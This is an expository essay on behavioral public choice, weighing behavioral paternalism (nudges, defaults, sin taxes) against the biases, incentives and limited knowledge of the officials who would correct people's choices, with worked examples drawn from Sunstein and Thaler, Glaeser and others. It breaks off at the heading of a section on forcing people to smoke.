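# Biases of the paternalist: behavioral public choice and the case against correcting other people's choices

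## What behavioral paternalism is and why the paternalist's own mistakes matter

Behavioral paternalism is the practice of steering or restricting people's choices to correct their mistakes, where a mistake is a choice that works against the person's own goals. It grew out of behavioral economics, which draws on psychology to study how people actually decide. Since the early 2000s, some economists and legal scholars have used its findings to argue that governments and employers could help people save more, eat better and sign fewer bad contracts, often without forbidding anything. Critics, many of them economists who study politics, reply that the people doing the helping have biases too, and usually jobs to protect. The field that grew around this criticism is called behavioral public choice.

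### Mistakes and the ways of correcting them

A bias is an error in a predictable direction. A commuter who leaves late every morning because he always expects a clear road has a bias, while one who misjudges the drive by a few minutes either way is only imprecise. As Lucas and Tasić (2015) explain in *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law*, a rational but poorly informed person would make random mistakes, so ignorance alone should not produce a bias. Because biased errors are predictable, other people can correct or exploit them.

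Advocates of paternalism cite present bias more often than any other bias. It means giving extra weight to immediate rewards in a way the person would later reject. For example, someone plans on Sunday to go running on Monday, turns off the alarm on Monday morning, and by evening wishes they had gone. The regret is part of the definition, so a person who always prefers sleep to running does not have present bias.

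Economists call the harm that such a mistake later does to the person who made it an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is harm to other people, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbors. A shopper who buys a coat on a credit card without thinking about the interest creates an internality, because the shopper will have to pay that interest next year. If the shopper had considered the interest and still wanted the coat, there would be no internality, even though the bill would be the same.

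Paternalists can respond to all this gently or forcefully. The gentle methods change choice architecture, the way options are presented, including their order and wording. Whoever arranges it is the choice architect. Much of the power lies in the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing, like the ringtone on a new phone. A nudge is a change in choice architecture meant to help the chooser, without bans or significant costs. The stock example is a cafeteria that moves the fruit to the front of the counter and the cake to the back. Schubert (2017), in *Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging*, also applies the word to deliberate changes that serve other people, such as reminder letters that get taxpayers to pay on time. Those letters may be good policy, but they are not paternalism, because they are meant to benefit the treasury.

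Soft paternalism steers people while leaving every option open, whereas hard paternalism taxes, restricts or removes options. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) give as a soft example a rule that employers must enroll workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, and as a hard example a ban on trans fats. They place "sin taxes" on unhealthy goods between the two, while Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, groups such taxes with prohibitions. Glaeser's usage is more convenient because a tax charges people for making the discouraged choice and a nudge does not.

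Older paternalists had less interest in what people wanted. Whitman's example, in the Mercatus Center's *The Case Against Nudging and the Paternalistic State*, is the temperance movement, which had an objective notion of the good and wanted to make drinkers comply with it. Behavioral paternalists promise to make people better off by their own standards. That promise is more attractive but also riskier, because a behavioral paternalist who closed the bars and found the drinkers miserable would have to admit that the policy had failed, whereas a temperance campaigner had no reason to think so.

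Nobody can directly observe another person's own standards, and the paternalist can't simply infer them from choices, since the paternalist's premise is that some choices are mistakes. According to Rizzo and Whitman, paternalists instead use psychological experiments, surveys, and the choices people make under ideal conditions, when they have perfect information and have reflected soberly. Someone, usually a government, then has to reconstruct people's standards from this evidence and turn them into a rule.

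### The same assumptions for officials

Public choice is the study of voters, politicians and officials as people who respond to incentives. A public choice economist would expect a mayor to repave the roads of a closely fought district in the month before an election. Public choice economists objected to the way economists used to describe in detail how selfish people behave in markets, then hand the resulting problems to a government assumed to have no interests of its own. When James Buchanan, one of the field's founders, won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986, the broadcaster Alistair Cooke told his listeners that it rested on the homely observation that politicians are no different from the rest of us. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025) retell the story in their encyclopedia entry *Behavioral symmetry*. They take from it the rule that an economist's model should give people the same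 motives in political institutions as in markets.

That rule concerned motives. According to Schnellenbach and Schubert (2014), in *Behavioral Political Economy*, behavioral economics then brought the old asymmetry back in another form, because its practitioners found biases in the market, assumed none in politics, and called on a "benevolent" government to step in. Behavioral public choice extends the rule to thinking by assuming that voters, politicians and officials have the biases found in consumers. Thomas (2019), in *Reapplying behavioral symmetry*, calls for this extension and applies it mainly to the experts who design policies. If an economist assumes that shoppers overrate vivid dangers, the economist should also assume, until somebody shows otherwise, that a regulator who read the same frightening newspaper story overrates them too.

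Early behavioral economists mostly ignored policymakers' own biases. In *Behavioral Public Choice*, Viscusi and Gayer (2015) cite the economist Niclas Berggren, who found that 95.5 percent of the behavioral economics articles he examined that proposed paternalistic policies contained no analysis of policymakers' cognitive abilities. The better-known advocates of paternalism do not dispute that policymakers are biased too. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, has written that every bias in individuals has a counterpart in the public sphere. Viscusi and Gayer complain that several other writers concede this without changing their approach.

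The demand for symmetry is a starting assumption. It doesn't establish how officials actually behave, because the same person may reason well in one setting and badly in another. Schnellenbach and Schubert argue that people with identical motives may think less carefully when they act as officials or voters, because care brings them little in politics. One vote, for example, almost never decides an election. Lucas and Tasić add that politicians and bureaucrats know others will bear most of the burden of their decisions, whereas a consumer who buys a bad car has to drive it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Schnellenbach and Schubert quote, thought that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

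But the setting can also favor the official. An official drafting a rule about soft drinks is not thirsty or standing in front of a vending machine. Viscusi and Gayer attribute to the advocates a belief that technocrats' training and work incline them toward slow, deliberate thinking. That belief is not foolish, since a person who makes poor choices about their own dessert can still judge well what others should eat. Critics who blame bad laws on voters' biases must likewise accept that the same people make mistakes when they shop.

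### Three objections and one tax

Critics of behavioral paternalism raise several objections, which are easy to confuse when grouped under a general heading such as "government failure". Rizzo and Whitman list them separately. Policymakers may share the biases of the people they want to help. They may have the wrong incentives, because of their own interests and lobbying. They may also lack the knowledge that a helpful policy requires. Rizzo and Whitman also worry that paternalism interferes with people's efforts to correct themselves, and that soft measures lead to hard ones. A tax on sugary drinks shows how the three main objections differ.

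The paternalist case for the tax is that it corrects for harm the buyer overlooks. Suppose each can will do its drinker 50 cents' worth of harm in later life, but present bias leads him to count only 30 cents of it when he buys. A 20-cent tax makes up the difference, so he buys as many cans as he would if he counted the full harm. In general, if *h* is the later harm and *β* is the share the buyer counts, the right tax is (1 − *β*)*h*. The cost of his illnesses to other taxpayers is a separate, non-paternalistic argument for the tax.

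Officials can be biased too. Whitman argues in Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism* (2010) that policymakers tend to reason from a prototype and neglect the true extent of a problem, and that the prototype in this field is the "junk-food junkie". A well-meaning official with nothing to gain might still set the tax at 60 cents for everybody because he mistakenly has such a drinker in mind.

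The objection from incentives applies even when officials don't make this kind of error. An official may calculate the 20 cents correctly and still write a different number into the law. Whitman points to milk producers, who favor ever-greater restrictions on soft drinks for reasons that have little to do with health. If they won a high tax with an exemption for sweetened milk, the policy would be bad for soft drink consumers but could be very good for an official who needs campaign money. Training officials to think more clearly would not change that incentive.

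As for knowledge, the example simply assumes the 20-cent figure. Real officials would have to estimate it, and their estimate would be wrong for most of the people who pay the tax. One customer counts the full 50 cents and buys her soda anyway. That isn't irrational in itself, as Whitman says of people who enjoy food more than good health. Her correct tax is zero, and a 20-cent tax leads her to give up drinks that were worth their full cost to her. Yet her receipts may look just like those of the man who will regret buying his soda. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study a planner who chooses options for a population of people who differ from one another and make mistakes, and conclude that finding the best policy takes extensive knowledge that planners rarely have.

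Any one of the three objections can fail while the others hold. If an independent board controlled the tax, and its members served a single long term and could not take money from any food company, the objection from incentives would lose most of its force. But the members could still fixate on the junk-food junkie, and they still couldn't tell the two customers apart. Statisticians with no biases at all would know no more about private tastes than other officials do, and if they answered to a politician who needed the dairy vote, their lack of bias would only make them better at serving the dairy industry.

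The third case, in which the paternalist has the knowledge but the other two faults remain, now seems less hypothetical than it once did. In 2017 Schubert thought it "hardly far-fetched" that governments would soon have algorithms able to predict a person's preferences better than the person could, and he set the knowledge objection aside for that reason. With such an algorithm, a city council could learn the right tax for each drinker, but it could still ignore those figures in the week after an alarming news report, or set different taxes to win votes.

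Two of the objections involve incentives, so they are easy to confuse. Lucas and Tasić observe that political actors have little at stake, which explains why they don't bother to correct their biases. The milk producers' ally in the legislature has a great deal at stake and is not careless. Making officials care more about results could cure carelessness, but it would solve the second problem only if they cared about the results for the drinkers.

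### The comparative test

Even if all three objections are true of the officials who wrote the tax, it might still be a good tax. If most drinkers are badly mistaken, a clumsy correction may be better than none. Likewise, even many experiments on weakness of will cannot show that the tax is a good idea, because they leave out the people who would set it. Evidence that people err justifies intervention only if the intervener would err less, or less harmfully.

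Viscusi and Gayer treat it as an open question whether private or public decision makers are more prone to bias. They liken this comparison to the older practice in public finance of weighing market failures against the failures of governments that try to fix them. Glaeser also holds that the debate must weigh private errors against public ones. He expects officials to do worse in general, for reasons he sets out in a set of simple models, but he allows that governments sometimes make the better decision.

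Behavioral public choice asks for evidence about the biases of both consumers and officials, which is more than most policy proposals supply. Gayer and Viscusi (2015), in a Brookings Institution summary of their article, urge agencies to measure how common and how large a bias is in the market they mean to regulate, rather than assume that a bias from the psychology literature must be at work there. Manski and Sheshinski recommend that economists who study policy treat the planner's rationality as limited too.

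Under the test, a paternalist who lacks evidence should leave people alone, and a defender of paternalism could fairly call that biased against intervention. The rule also makes little sense for defaults if Thaler and Sunstein are right that there must often be one. Leaving people alone then means keeping the existing default, so the comparison is between two defaults that both influence what people choose.

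A policy can reduce the number of mistakes and still increase the total loss, because some mistakes are larger than others. Imagine a company with 1,000 new employees and a voluntary pension plan. Of these employees, 300 would like to join but never get round to it, and each loses $200 a year as a result, or $60,000 in total. The company then changes the default so that everyone joins unless they opt out. The 300 now save, but the new default also enrolls 100 people who ought to pay off their credit card debts first. It costs each of them $800 a year in extra interest, or $80,000 in total. The number of mistakes has fallen by two thirds, but the total loss has risen by a third. If the extra interest were $100 each instead, the total loss would fall to $10,000.

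Schubert reports Thaler and Sunstein's reply to cases like this: the freedom to opt out works as a safety valve when the choice architect gets it wrong. Any of the 100 can leave the plan by filling in a form, but they may well not, since the inertia that kept the first group out can just as easily keep the second group in.

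## The case for steering choices, and the claim that steering cannot be avoided

Paternalists defend steering partly on the grounds that people are free to opt out. They also argue that people choose badly often enough to need help, and that any institution that presents options will steer people whether it means to or not. If steering is unavoidable, the objection that officials are biased is weaker, because officials can at least try to steer well.

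### The argument from mistakes

The early claims were modest. In a 1998 article quoted by Glaeser, the legal scholar Christine Jolls, with Sunstein and Thaler, concluded that people's limited rationality supports "a skepticism about antipaternalism, but not an affirmative defense of paternalism". They called this view anti-antipaternalism. On this view, economists should check market by market whether people are the best judges of their own welfare, instead of presuming it. Someone could hold the view and still oppose every paternalistic law, if officials always turned out to be worse judges than the people themselves.

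Two of the three went further in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003), which argued that employers and governments should try to steer people toward better choices while leaving them free to refuse. Their term "libertarian paternalism" means roughly the same as soft paternalism. They reject as obviously false the assumption that almost everyone, almost all the time, chooses better for themselves than anyone else could choose for them. Their example is a chess novice, who will lose to an experienced opponent by making moves that a few hints would have improved. They suggest that people choose well where they have practice and good information, as with ice cream flavors, and less well among medical treatments or investments.

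Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Thaler ran with the economist Shlomo Benartzi. The researchers showed employees the range of retirement incomes to expect from each of three unlabeled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their coworkers. Only 20 percent of the employees preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Because they were judging by their own standards, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that an investment choice reveals what the investor wants. But the median portfolio came from coworkers' choices and was not designed by an expert or official, so the result is weak evidence that a planner would have done better.

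On the other side, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that people value the things they buy for themselves more highly than gifts. Sunstein and Thaler accept the finding and answer that shoppers know what they like when they make ordinary purchases. That answer is reasonable, but it limits the argument from inexperience. The argument can't justify a soda tax, for example, because the people who pay the tax know what soda tastes like.

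### Asymmetric paternalism

Any rule that helps people who err will also apply to people who don't. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, gives the example of airbags. In practice, a regulator must require them in every car or in none, although some buyers would do better to spend the money on a trip. For such cases, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test they call asymmetric paternalism, which favors policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to fully rational people.

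A good example is the cooling-off period in a 1972 Federal Trade Commission rule, which lets people who buy from a door-to-door seller cancel within three days. A customer who wants an encyclopedia loses almost nothing under the rule, and one who signed to make the salesman leave can cancel.

Let *p* be the share of people who err, *B* the benefit of a policy to each of them, and *C* its cost to each of the others. The policy does more good than harm, leaving aside the expense of running it, if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose 5 of every 100 buyers save $300 each by canceling, while the other 95 each lose a dollar's worth of time on the extra paperwork. The gain is $1,500 and the loss $95. If officials have badly overestimated the problem and only one buyer in 100 needs the rule, the gain is still $300 and the loss $99. A rule that does more good than harm despite such an error should appeal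 to people who don't trust officials to measure biases well.

The test works less well for defaults, because it divides people into those who err and those who are fully rational. The employees with credit card debts in the pension example were in neither group, since they had been right to stay out of the plan but failed to leave it once enrolled. If *q* is the share of people harmed this way and *D* is the harm to each, the condition becomes *pB* > (1 − *p* − *q*)*C* + *qD*. In that company, *qD* alone was larger than *pB*. A cooling-off period doesn't harm people this way, since a buyer who does nothing keeps what he agreed to buy. A default can be asymmetric too, but only if the people it doesn't suit opt out.

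### The inevitability argument

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known argument doesn't depend on how many people err. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She has to put something first. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks is best for the customers, arrange it at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or give people what they would choose on their own. Few people would defend the random arrangement or the fattening one. The last option is impossible if what people choose depends on the arrangement, even though it sounds neutral.

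An employer has the same problem with a worker who never returns the savings form. The payroll office has to deduct some percentage of his pay, even if the percentage is zero, and no law of nature makes zero the right number. Kniess (2022), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, calls this the inevitability argument when its advocates apply it to governments. Its steps are roughly these:

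1. Some institutions have to arrange options one way or another.
2. Every arrangement open to them affects what people choose.
3. People often have no settled preference that the arrangement could simply follow.
4. Some arrangements leave people better off than others.
5. Therefore, whoever sets the arrangement should set it for the choosers' good.

It is hard to deny that a cafeteria has to arrange its food in some way. There is also good evidence that defaults affect what people choose. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrollment in a savings plan raised initial enrollment from 49 to 86 percent. Car insurance provides a natural experiment. New Jersey gave drivers a cheap policy without the full right to sue unless they paid extra for it, and about 20 percent did. Pennsylvania included the full right in a more expensive policy and let drivers give it up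 for a lower premium, and 75 percent kept it. Drivers' preferences are unlikely to differ enough between the two states to explain that gap.

An institution still steers people's choices when it gives them information without a recommendation. Benartzi and Thaler asked members of a retirement plan to divide their money between a stock fund and a bond fund. Members who saw the funds' yearly returns put about 40 percent into stocks, while those who saw thirty-year returns calculated from the same history put in 90 percent.

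Still, the second step is too strong if it covers every choice. As Sunstein and Thaler point out, a shop that made asparagus ice cream the default would annoy its customers without changing what they order. Some arrangements also have weaker effects than others. A doctor has to describe an operation somehow, and patients agree to it more readily when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die. But the doctor can give both figures, which may make her wording matter less even though it isn't neutral.

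### From affecting a choice to choosing for someone's good

The fifth step of the argument does not follow from the fourth, and the word "paternalism" hides the gap. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence choices so as to make the choosers better off. A director who draws lots for the order of the food is not attempting this, so by their definition she has avoided paternalism, even though she has affected what people eat.

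Yet Thaler and Sunstein (2003) conclude in *Libertarian Paternalism*, a shorter version for economists, that paternalism is often unavoidable "in the form of effects on individual choices". Although those effects may well be unavoidable, trying to do people good is optional. Thaler and Sunstein partly concede this when they call the alternatives to paternalism unattractive, since that implies there are alternatives.

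Sunstein makes the claim more carefully in the more recent *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, where he says that some form of choice architecture is inevitable and that it will nudge. That is true if "nudge" means any influence. But the word usually implies an intervention, as it does in Adrien Barton and Till Grüne-Yanoff's definition, which Hands (2021) adopts in *Libertarian Paternalism*. In that sense, a person's surroundings can influence him without anyone nudging him.

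The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object on these grounds. In a passage quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018), they find something paternalistic, and "not merely beneficent", in policies designed to exploit people's psychological foibles, even for their own benefit. According to *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich 2015), they think that attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation threaten liberty, broadly understood. Because they object to attempts, the reason for an arrangement matters. If the soup comes first because the pots are heavy and the kitchen door is at that end, customers will eat more soup, but nobody has tried to use their inattention to manage their diet.

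A paternalist can reply that once the director knows what the order does, leaving the cake in front means knowingly letting people eat more of it. The reply has some force, since it would be odd for her to ignore the difference when two orders are equally convenient and one is clearly healthier. But knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it, and she may have other good reasons for her order, such as a faster line or a smaller bill for wasted food. The fact that she has to choose some order doesn't oblige her to put her customers' health above all of these.

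The fifth step is most convincing when the choice architect has no competing reason and nearly everyone affected would agree on the better result. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking with pre-tax income, the University of Chicago made pre-tax payment the default. Parking there cost as much as $1,200 a year, and Sunstein and Thaler suspect that under the opposite default many professors, probably including themselves, would still have had the sign-up form buried in their offices. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges*, does not oppose such designs and gives the example of parking exits that make drivers take back their credit cards before the gate opens. Presumably few drivers, if any, would want the gate to open first.

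### Other ways to set a default

Choice architects don't have to rely on their own view of what is good for people, but the best alternative depends on why defaults stick. Sunstein and Thaler suggest several reasons: people take the default as advice, never get round to changing it, grow attached to what they already have, or have no clear preference. They say the inevitability argument doesn't depend much on which of these is right. But the remedies differ. If people have lost a form, asking them to decide may solve the problem, whereas people with no view about bond funds won't acquire one just because they are asked.

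Random order is a better option than the cafeteria story suggests. Several American states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballots, because the top line may be worth votes and nobody wants an election official to give it to the candidate the official thinks is best for voters. The order may still affect individual voters, but no official is using it to steer them. Random assignment would be a poor way to set contributions to a savings plan, since a worker assigned a 15 percent contribution by lottery would have good reason to complain. Rotation makes sense when people care more about keeping the choice architect's opinions out of the decision than about getting the best default.

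Active choice, which requires people to say yes or no, seems to avoid a default. The economist James Choi and his colleagues found that it produces more enrollment in savings plans than an opt-in rule but less than automatic enrollment. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that automatic enrollment may therefore be better, if saving is good for people. But if the workforces are comparable, some of the people enrolled automatically would have said no if asked directly. Either they would have been wrong to refuse, or the default is overriding an answer the employer could have gotten by asking.

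Sunstein replies that forcing people to choose is itself paternalistic when they would rather not. Some employees don't want to study pension plans, and an employer who makes them do so for their own good overrides a preference too. Doerfler finds this persuasive in *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose*, and compares such employees to drivers who let a GPS plan the route. In his recent essay, Sunstein goes further and says that respecting a wish not to choose is the opposite of paternalism.

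He is right about people who have that wish. But an employer may require an answer only because it doesn't know what its workers want, and by Sunstein and Thaler's definition that isn't paternalism, even if the form irritates them. The GPS comparison also overlooks that the driver picked the device and typed in the destination, while a worker who ignores a letter from the payroll office may have delegated the decision or may not have opened the letter. The employer could find out by adding a third box to the form for people who want the plan's managers to decide for them.

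The wish to hand over decisions also varies between groups. Doerfler describes surveys in which Sunstein asked people whether they would like a system that automatically bought household goods when they ran out. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said yes, but a nationally representative sample was far less keen. Sunstein wondered whether young people are more comfortable with such technology. Doerfler's alternative explanation is that the students had more money. Someone with little in the bank may need to decide which week to spend $20 on toilet paper. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason for choice architects not to assume that everyone finds decisions a nuisance.

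Active choice also becomes less attractive as the number of options grows. When Sweden partly privatized its pensions, it offered 456 funds and urged people to pick their own instead of taking the default. About two thirds did. The most popular fund, with about 4 percent of the market, invested mainly in technology stocks, which had just risen sharply. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that forcing the remaining third to choose would not have been an improvement, and that seems right.

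A planner could also set the default that most people would choose if they were well informed. This works for pre-tax parking, where the answer is obvious. But it is hard to reconcile with the third step of the inevitability argument, which says that people often have no settled preference. If they don't, there may be no informed wish for the default to follow. For example, a British study of road safety asked people what they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of death by 4 in 100,000, starting the questions at either £25 or £75. On the study's figures, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, and people who started at £75 would pay at least £232. A planner who wanted to follow the public's wishes would first have to decide which group's answers to use.

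The economist Robert Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, objects to the picture of the mind behind such exercises. They complain, in a phrase Hands quotes, that behavioral welfare economics "models human beings as faulty Econs". "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's word for the perfectly rational person of the textbooks. The model assumes that everyone has consistent preferences beneath their mistakes, and that the planner only has to remove the mistakes. If those preferences don't exist, a planner who says he is carrying out people's informed wishes may be supplying some of those wishes. Thaler and Sunstein could answer that they want to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. But the more they rely on an objective measure, the less they can claim to be helping people by those people's own standards.

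They also suggest choosing whichever default leads the fewest people to opt out, on the theory that people who stay are satisfied enough. Madrian and Shea's results count against this. The automatic plan they studied set contributions at 3 percent of pay and put all the money in a money market fund, a very cautious investment. About 61 percent of employees kept exactly that package, though only 1 percent had chosen it before it became the default. People may stay with a default because they like it or because they haven't looked at it.

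### Whether inevitability licenses the state

Some people accept all this for private employers but object when the government does the steering. Employees can sometimes change jobs, and a cafeteria that serves healthy but horrible food will lose customers if it has any competition. Sunstein and Thaler admit that governments face less of this pressure and that organized interests may influence what governments do, but they reply that governments have to set starting points too.

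Steering can't be avoided in one large part of the law. If an employment contract doesn't mention dismissal, a court has to decide whether the employer may fire the worker at will or only for cause. Experiments suggest that such rules affect what people want as well as what they get. When law students imagined that the law gave them two weeks of vacation, the median student would give up $6,000 in salary for two more. When they imagined that the law already gave them the extra weeks, the median student wanted $13,000 to part with them. A legislature that keeps the old rule therefore can't claim to have left people alone, and it owes them a reason for the rule, as the cafeteria director owes her customers a reason for the order of the food. The government is in the same position when it runs a pension plan for its own staff or designs a tax form.

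But none of this gives the government a reason to rearrange the food in a private cafeteria, which will be in some order without government involvement. Similarly, a legislature doesn't have to pass a law requiring private employers to enroll their workers automatically. If it does, it replaces the employer's default with its own. The law may be excellent, particularly if employers set defaults to suit themselves, but its supporters need to show that legislators will choose better than employers.

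A defender of the argument might answer that a government that could change the employer's default and doesn't has, in effect, chosen it. By that standard the government also chooses the layout of every bakery, since it could regulate those too. If the government is responsible for everything it permits, that responsibility is no help in deciding which things it should take over.

Sunstein and Thaler's proposals often go beyond what is inevitable, as they acknowledge. They consider moving desserts to a separate part of the cafeteria, and making workers wait or see an adviser before they can leave a savings plan. They also praise Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that Thaler and Benartzi designed, in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, those who joined increased their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of pay over three raises.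 They had volunteered, so the figure doesn't show what the scheme would do for a whole workforce. It is still a respectable argument for offering the scheme, but the argument doesn't depend on steering being unavoidable.

Whitman thinks, in Cato Unbound, that calling steering inevitable is itself a use of framing, because people tend to accept a question in the form they first hear it. Sunstein and Thaler invite readers to stop asking whether to be paternalistic and ask instead which paternalistic option to choose. A reader who does this no longer considers whether the government should leave the matter to someone else.

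## The argument that officials err more than the people they correct

Few behavioral economists who recommend paternalism have argued in print that officials would choose better than the people they correct. Niclas Berggren reviewed ten years of ten leading journals and found 323 articles in behavioral economics, of which 67 (20.7 percent) recommended a paternalistic policy. Of those 67, 64 (95.5 percent) did not discuss policymakers' rationality, and only two analyzed policymakers in the same way as consumers.

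The count reveals a gap in the literature, but the policies may still have been good ones. In the blog post *Biased Behavioral Econ*, the economist Bryan Caplan says Berggren makes too much of the mere fact that officials have biases. He thinks the important question is whether those biases are serious enough to make the policies do more harm than good. Critics therefore need a reason to expect officials to do worse than the people they correct, or examples of officials doing so.

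### Errors that respond to incentives

Glaeser's explanation is that error is endogenous, meaning that its frequency depends on people's incentives to avoid it and on other people's incentives to cause it. If biases were fixed, there would be little reason to expect more of them in officials than in consumers. People seem to make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose. Glaeser cites a study in which customers shopped around more for a prescription drug if they had no insurance or would need the drug regularly. Better-paid employees, who lose more from a bad savings decision, are less likely to stay with the default retirement plan.

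Higher stakes don't always make people more accurate. In a well-known type of experiment, people agree that the shorter of two lines is longer because actors posing as fellow subjects have just said so. When researchers raised the stakes in a similar experiment, conformity fell by half on easy tasks but rose on hard ones. This is a problem for Glaeser's argument, since paternalists worry most about hard decisions such as choosing a pension.

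Glaeser's models concern an activity such as smoking, which brings a benefit *B* and has a true cost of *C* + *ε*. The true cost is greater than *B*, so nobody should smoke. But people who don't know the true cost think it is only *C*, which is less than *B*, and they smoke. A citizen knows the truth with probability *P*, and an official who decides for everybody knows it with probability *π*. The official does better only if *π* > *P*. So far there is no reason to expect either to be larger, but Glaeser gives three reasons to expect *P* to be.

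### An official with less at stake

Before looking into the matter, the citizen thinks the cost is equally likely to be *C* + *ε* or *C* − *ε*. It averages *C*, so he would smoke. Finding out the truth helps him only if the news is bad, in which case he avoids a loss of *ε* + *C* − *B*. If the news is good, he smokes as he would have anyway. Finding out is therefore worth half of that loss to him on average. It also takes effort, *K*(*P*), and each further bit of certainty takes more effort than the last. He stops when the next bit costs as much as it is worth:

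*K*′(*P*) = 0.5(*ε* + *C* − *B*)

The official faces the same problem but cares only *β* times as much about the citizen's welfare as the citizen does, where *β* is less than 1:

*K*′(*π*) = 0.5*β*(*ε* + *C* − *B*)

Glaeser allows that officials may be strongly altruistic, but he doubts that anyone believes officials would try as hard to protect a stranger's lungs as the stranger would.

Suppose that *K*′(*P*) = *P* and that smoking leaves a person 1.6 worse off. The citizen then learns the truth with probability 0.8, and an official with *β* = 0.5 learns it with probability 0.4. Citizens who choose for themselves lose 0.32 on average, because each has a 20 percent chance of losing 1.6. If the official chooses for them, their average loss is 0.96.

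The gap between the two also widens as the possible mistake grows. If the net loss from smoking were only 0.8, the probabilities would be 0.4 for the citizen and 0.2 for the official. Glaeser thinks discoveries about human error strengthen the case against paternalism because citizens respond to a bigger danger more than officials do. However, the gap shrinks once citizens are certain of the truth. With a loss of 3, the citizen's probability is 1 and the official's is 0.75.

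Glaeser counts only the mistakes, not the effort people make to avoid them. In this example each citizen loses 0.32 through effort and the same amount through mistakes. One official's effort, divided among thousands of citizens, takes almost nothing from each. If effort counts, an official who learns the truth with a probability above 0.6 leaves the citizens better off, even though each of them would have learned it with a probability of 0.8.

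The result reverses if the official considers all the citizens together, because one investigation into smoking can serve a whole town. An official who values the total welfare of *N* citizens will study until *K*′(*π*) = 0.5*βN*(*ε* + *C* − *B*), and so will learn more than each citizen does once *βN* > 1. With *β* = 0.5, three citizens are enough. In a town of 10,000, the official would learn more than the residents even if she cared about each resident's welfare only a thousandth as much as the resident did.

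Glaeser says that such economies of scale could overturn his result. But he attributes the advantage to information being a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and he denies that this justifies paternalism. The official could publish her findings and let people decide. Private organizations can also spread the cost of research, as *Consumer Reports* did among 6.8 million subscribers. These are good replies where people lack information, but more information doesn't help the runner who turns off the alarm knowing that he will regret it. Glaeser leaves such failures of self-control out of his models.

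Officials also probably don't add up welfare in this way. A regulator's pay and promotion don't double when a rule covers twice as many people, so she might not study a rule for a million people any more carefully than one for a thousand.

### One official is cheaper to fool

Glaeser's second reason is that other people may cause the errors. A firm earns *J* from each person who smokes and can pay to spread the belief that smoking is harmless. Misleading *N* consumers costs it *g*(*N*)*h*(1 − *P*), and misleading one official costs *g*(1)*h*(1 − *π*). The function *g* rises with the number of people, and *h* rises ever more steeply with the probability of error. The firm spends until the cost of raising that probability slightly more equals the added revenue. This gives *NJ* = *g*(*N*)*h*′(1 − *P*) when consumers decide and *NJ* = *g*(1)*h*′(1 − *π*) when the official does. By misleading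 the official, the firm gains all *N* customers at the cost of misleading one person.

Suppose there are 100 consumers, *g*(*N*) = √*N*, *h*′(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P*, and the firm would earn 0.8 if everyone smoked. Consumers then err with probability 0.08 and the official with probability 0.8.

To support the assumption about costs, Glaeser notes that the drug company Pfizer spent $2.96 billion on advertising in one year, while the whole health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000. He acknowledges that these totals don't measure how much it costs to change a person's mind. Companies would also spend little on lobbying if it rarely worked.

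The calculation assumes that the official is as easy to fool as one consumer. If she were ten times harder to fool, because she had a staff and had heard the sales pitch before, she would err no more often than the 100 consumers. With a million consumers, she would have to be a thousand times harder to fool. Glaeser adds that divided government raises the firm's costs, since the firm may have to persuade a legislature, an executive and the courts. His model also leaves out anyone who pays to spread the truth, as health charities and rival firms sometimes do.

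### Voters who cannot change the result

The third reason is that voters have little incentive to learn the truth. Two candidates disagree about whether smoking is worthwhile, and the winner decides for everyone. A voter's research benefits him only if his vote decides the election, which he thinks will happen with probability *q*. He therefore studies until *K*′(*P*) = 0.5*q*(*ε* + *C* − *B*). With *q* = 0.05 and the earlier numbers, he learns the truth with probability 0.04, compared with 0.8 when he buys cigarettes for himself. In most elections, the chance that one vote decides the result is far below 5 percent. Glaeser's evidence that voters know little includes a 1998 poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought the government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare.

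Elections have the advantage that they can protect people who would choose badly on their own. If voters learn independently and each is right with probability 0.8, the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be right, and its decision will also apply to the fifth who are wrong. But if that probability is 0.04, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and the few who know better will have to accept its decision.

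But that last result requires uninformed voters to be biased as well as ignorant, so that they all make the same mistake. Suppose 400 of 10,000 voters know the truth and the other 9,600 guess at random. The guesses roughly cancel out, so the 400 will nearly always decide the election correctly. In Glaeser's model, voters who do no research all expect smoking to be worth it, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

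### Forcing people to smoke

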